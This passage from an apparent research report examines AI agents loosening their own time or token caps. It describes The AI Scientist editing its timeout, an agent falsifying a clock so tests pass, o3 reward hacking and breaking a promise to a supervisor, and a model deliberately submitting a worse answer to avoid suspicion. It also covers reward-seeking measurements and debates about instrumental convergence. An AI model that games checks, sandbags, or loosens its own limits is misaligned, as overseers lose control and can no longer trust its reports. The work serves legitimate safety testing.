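For a cap, the tester can give the agent the hours it would gain by tampering and see whether the tampering stops. The table shows what several changes do to the running example:

| Change | *Work* | *Raise* | *Disable* | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (cap of 6) | 6 | 8 | 10 | *disable* |
| Cap of 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | *raise* or *disable* |
| Cap of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | all three |
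| Cap of 10, with a cost of 0.1 points for tampering | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | *work* |
| Cap of 6, with more disk space | 6 | 8 | 10 | *disable* |

A cap of 10 makes *work* as good as *disable*, as the definition of intention requires. But an agent that is indifferent between the two plans might still disable enforcement, which is why the equivalence proof needs its second condition. A small penalty for tampering breaks the tie. If the agent disables enforcement at a cap of six but not in the fourth row, it was probably tampering to get more time.

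A cap of nine is too small a change to remove the incentive, because the agent still gains a point by tampering. A tester who stopped there might wrongly conclude that time wasn't the reason. The extra disk space is a control, like the word "apple". If tampering also stops when the agent gets disk space it doesn't need, the agent may be reacting to the change itself.

If the agent keeps tampering at a cap of 10 despite the downside, it may have learned tampering as a habit, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. It may also have overestimated how long the task takes, or it may benefit in some other way. For example, the enforcement program might slow the agent's work as well as enforcing the cap. The tester would then have to both remove the slowdown and raise the cap, since doing only one would leave the agent with a reason to tamper.

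The agent has to know about the higher cap before it plans, but a message announcing extra time could affect its behaviour in other ways, as naming the explosive did. Letting the agent read its cap from the same place in every run is safer. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) has a suitable setup, in which agents have ten hours and five million tokens and can check both balances at any time. Calls to the agent's own model count against the token budget, so the agent can't get around the cap by delegating to a copy of itself.

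### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known report of an agent changing its own limit comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In a later account included in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the system's developers say that the limit was two hours and that the system tried to change it to four after reaching it.

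*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a blog post from the time, presented the edit as an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals will pursue the same means, such as more resources. One reader who had examined the released code disagreed. In that code, the time limit is in a separate program that runs the experiments and that the system can't edit. The edit in the published screenshot appeared to be in the experiment file, which the system had been asked to modify. The reader thought an earlier version might have had a time limit in that file, but couldn't confirm it.

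Suppose an experiment needs three hours. The two readings have different diagrams:

| Reading | Diagram | Effect of changing two hours to four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The edited number was the enforcing limit | The decision has an arrow to the cap level | The experiment finishes |
| The edited number was a copy, and a separate two-hour limit was also in force | The decision has an arrow to the copy but not to the cap level | The experiment still stops after two hours |

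If the first reading is right, the system could gain by changing its cap. If the second is right, the system couldn't reach the real cap, so it had no incentive over the cap level, and editing the copy achieved nothing. It may still have intended to get more time, if it mistook the copy for the real limit. Dharna and colleagues describe the edits as changes to the system's "own execution scripts" but also call the limit the "experiment timeout", so their description doesn't settle which reading is right.

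The reader's other objection applies to both readings. The released prompts and code contained no instruction to leave the time limit alone, so the edit may not have broken any rule. This makes the case a weaker example of misbehaviour, but it doesn't affect the incentive, since a longer limit is just as useful to an agent that is allowed to set it.

Another reader compared the system to a junior engineer who raises a time limit to make a failing test pass. Giving the system four hours wouldn't show whether it had misunderstood the limit in this way or was deliberately trying to escape a constraint, because in both cases the edits would stop once the experiments finished in time. A tester could instead keep the two-hour limit and tell the system that only the operator may change it. A system that had misunderstood should then leave the limit alone. The developers reported only that such edits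 happened occasionally, so their exact rate is unknown.

### Other changes to limits

Later reports include a few cases that involve a meter, a budget or a deadline. None of them shows an agent switching off enforcement.

In *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a course project, agents had to write a sorting program that ran within a time limit. They could edit both the program and the tests. After several failed attempts, one agent made the clock report shorter times and described this in its notes as its only remaining option. The time limit determined whether the program passed and didn't cut the agent off, so the agent was tampering with an input to its score. The behavioural test would be to relax the limit until an honest solution could pass, then check whether the agent still tampered with the clock.

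o3 caused a similar problem in METR's tests by interfering with the timing of its code. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes a one-week project that ran o3 on a task from the same benchmark, in which the model has to make a training program faster. A language model acting as judge found reward hacking in all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the number to three in ten. The exact rates are uncertain with so few runs, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

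Ramp Labs, part of the finance company Ramp, let coding agents decide whether to increase their own token budgets. Agents approved the increase 97 per cent of the time when approval was the default, and 79 per cent of the time when the prompt presented both choices neutrally. The agents had permission to approve increases, so doing so wasn't tampering, and refusing meant abandoning a task they had been told to finish. Ramp Labs responded by giving the decision to a separate approver, which removes the arrow from the coding agent's decision to the cap level.

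In the o3 and Ramp Labs tests, different wording changed the agents' behaviour even though the benefit of a faster time or a larger budget stayed the same. A diagram can show that an agent would gain from a looser cap, but not how often the agent will loosen it.

An agent can also change a limit without gaining from it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five research agents each spent 6.5 to 11.7 hours working on a first draft. In three runs, the software shortened the agent's conversation history, and the agent then mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. One of these agents noticed the error and withdrew the extension. All five agents finished their drafts within the original limit, so none needed the extra time. Someone counting changed deadlines would have found three cases of apparent tampering, even though all three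 were mistakes.

### Whether training makes models seek reward

A diagram of a capped agent needs a utility node, and analysts often use the training score as that node. But a model trained on a score may pursue something else, such as what its users want. The predictions in the earlier sections are more likely to hold if the model does pursue the score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on OpenAI models. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. Like the test of intention, their method checks whether the model adapts to a change, but it changes the model's beliefs instead of its environment.

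The method has three steps:

1. Generate thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the model's developers or users prefer the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

What the grader wants must conflict with what someone else wants, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. The model is less likely to recognise a test if it learns these beliefs in training instead of from the prompt.

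Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at four stages of a training run without safety training. Most of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

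Another test is closer to a cap. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
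| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on its belief about the grader's preferences. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The reference cap removes the incentive by giving no credit for work after a fixed hour, but a reward-seeking model would respond to that rule only if it believed the grader applied it. An operator could check this by training one copy of the model on documents in which the grader ignores work past the cap and another on documents in which the grader credits that work, then comparing how often each copy loosens the cap.

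The o3 versions tested were intermediate ones, not the model that OpenAI released. When Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party, but it was wrong on three of four tests when a model trained to please users faced a conflict with the grader. Training to exploit tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

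Reward-seeking can also depend on the situation. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) discusses the idea that a model pursues its score when a task looks like a graded exercise, for example because it has hidden tests or an explicit numerical score. It cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports that the model reasoned aloud about its evaluation more often in tests and training than in deployment. A model might therefore loosen a cap in a benchmark but not in ordinary work, so the test with extra hours should resemble the conditions in which the agent will run.

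Højmark and colleagues also collect incidents from system cards and METR's evaluations. In one, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. In another, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested on its standard agent setup. These incidents make it more plausible that an agent would tamper with a cap, but they don't show that it would, because they concern how a model's work is graded.

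### A study in which instrumental behaviour fell

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) found that further training can also reduce behaviour of this kind. They tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. Two came from earlier stages of training, and the other 14 from reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Each version responded to the same 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each response expressed this kind of reasoning.

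| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning | Agreement between two judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning and preference training | 25.0% | – |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Anyone who compared only the first and last versions would have missed the rise and fall. The peak is less certain than the final drop, because the second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, disagreed with GPT-4o on almost half of the responses at the peak. A preliminary test of a larger, 32-billion-parameter version also found a drop, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

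The o3 and OLMo-3 results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Alparslan and colleagues measured what a model writes when a prompt describes a scenario, while Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's actions depend on its beliefs about the grader. A reward-seeking model could even produce fewer suspicious responses if it expected a grader to dislike them, though neither study tested this explanation.

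Alparslan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning that checks one answer at a time may create less pressure to seek power than other kinds. The path criterion supports a narrower claim. If a model only answers mathematics questions and can't affect its limits during training, training never rewards it for loosening them. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that trains with access to its own settings, and the OLMo-3 results provide little evidence about how such an agent would behave.

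### Objections to instrumental convergence

Philosophers have criticised the general claim that intelligent agents will seek resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three versions of it:

- *Goal realization*: some things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
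- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed.

Thorstad argues that the first claim doesn't establish the second, and that leading arguments fail to establish the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

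The analysis of a cap starts with a much smaller claim, that one agent with a given objective would score higher with more hours. This doesn't require showing that most agents want more time, or that this agent would harm anyone to get it. The bank example still matters because the objective in the diagram may leave out something the agent cares about. If the agent in the running example also had an aversion to tampering worth 5 points, *disable* would score 5 and *raise* 3, so the agent would choose *work*, which scores 6.

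The philosopher Gallow makes a different criticism, about agents whose desires are chosen at random. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) summarises Gallow's conclusion that such agents have only a bias towards certain choices, and that the argument doesn't establish a bias towards self-preservation. Clark answers that some incentives follow directly from a given goal. An agent whose goal takes time to achieve loses something if people stop it early, however common such goals are. The same reasoning applies to a cap. Clark concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. In the running example the size is known to be 4 points, but a prediction would also require knowing what else the agent weighs against them.

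The table separates what each objection affects:

| Objection | Most agents would seek more resources | This objective rewards a looser cap | This agent will loosen its cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The result depends on which goals are typical | Weakened | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Wanting resources doesn't imply seeking them at catastrophic cost | Only the catastrophic version is weakened | Unaffected | Unaffected |
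| Agents have several goals | Weakened | Unaffected, if the objective is complete | Weakened |
| Trained agents may not maximise any objective | Weakened | Unaffected | Weakened |

The theorems don't cover some agents. Clark notes that a shutdown proposal by Thornley gives an agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. No single utility function can represent such preferences, so the definition of an instrumental control incentive, which requires one, doesn't apply.

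Thorstad also argues that language models understand human values well enough to avoid the crude mistakes of simpler systems. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The o3 experiment suggests that such understanding may not be enough. In one run, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated broken commitments as unacceptable, then reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed, and broke its promise. An agent's answer to a question about its cap is therefore weaker evidence than what it does when the cap is about to stop its work.
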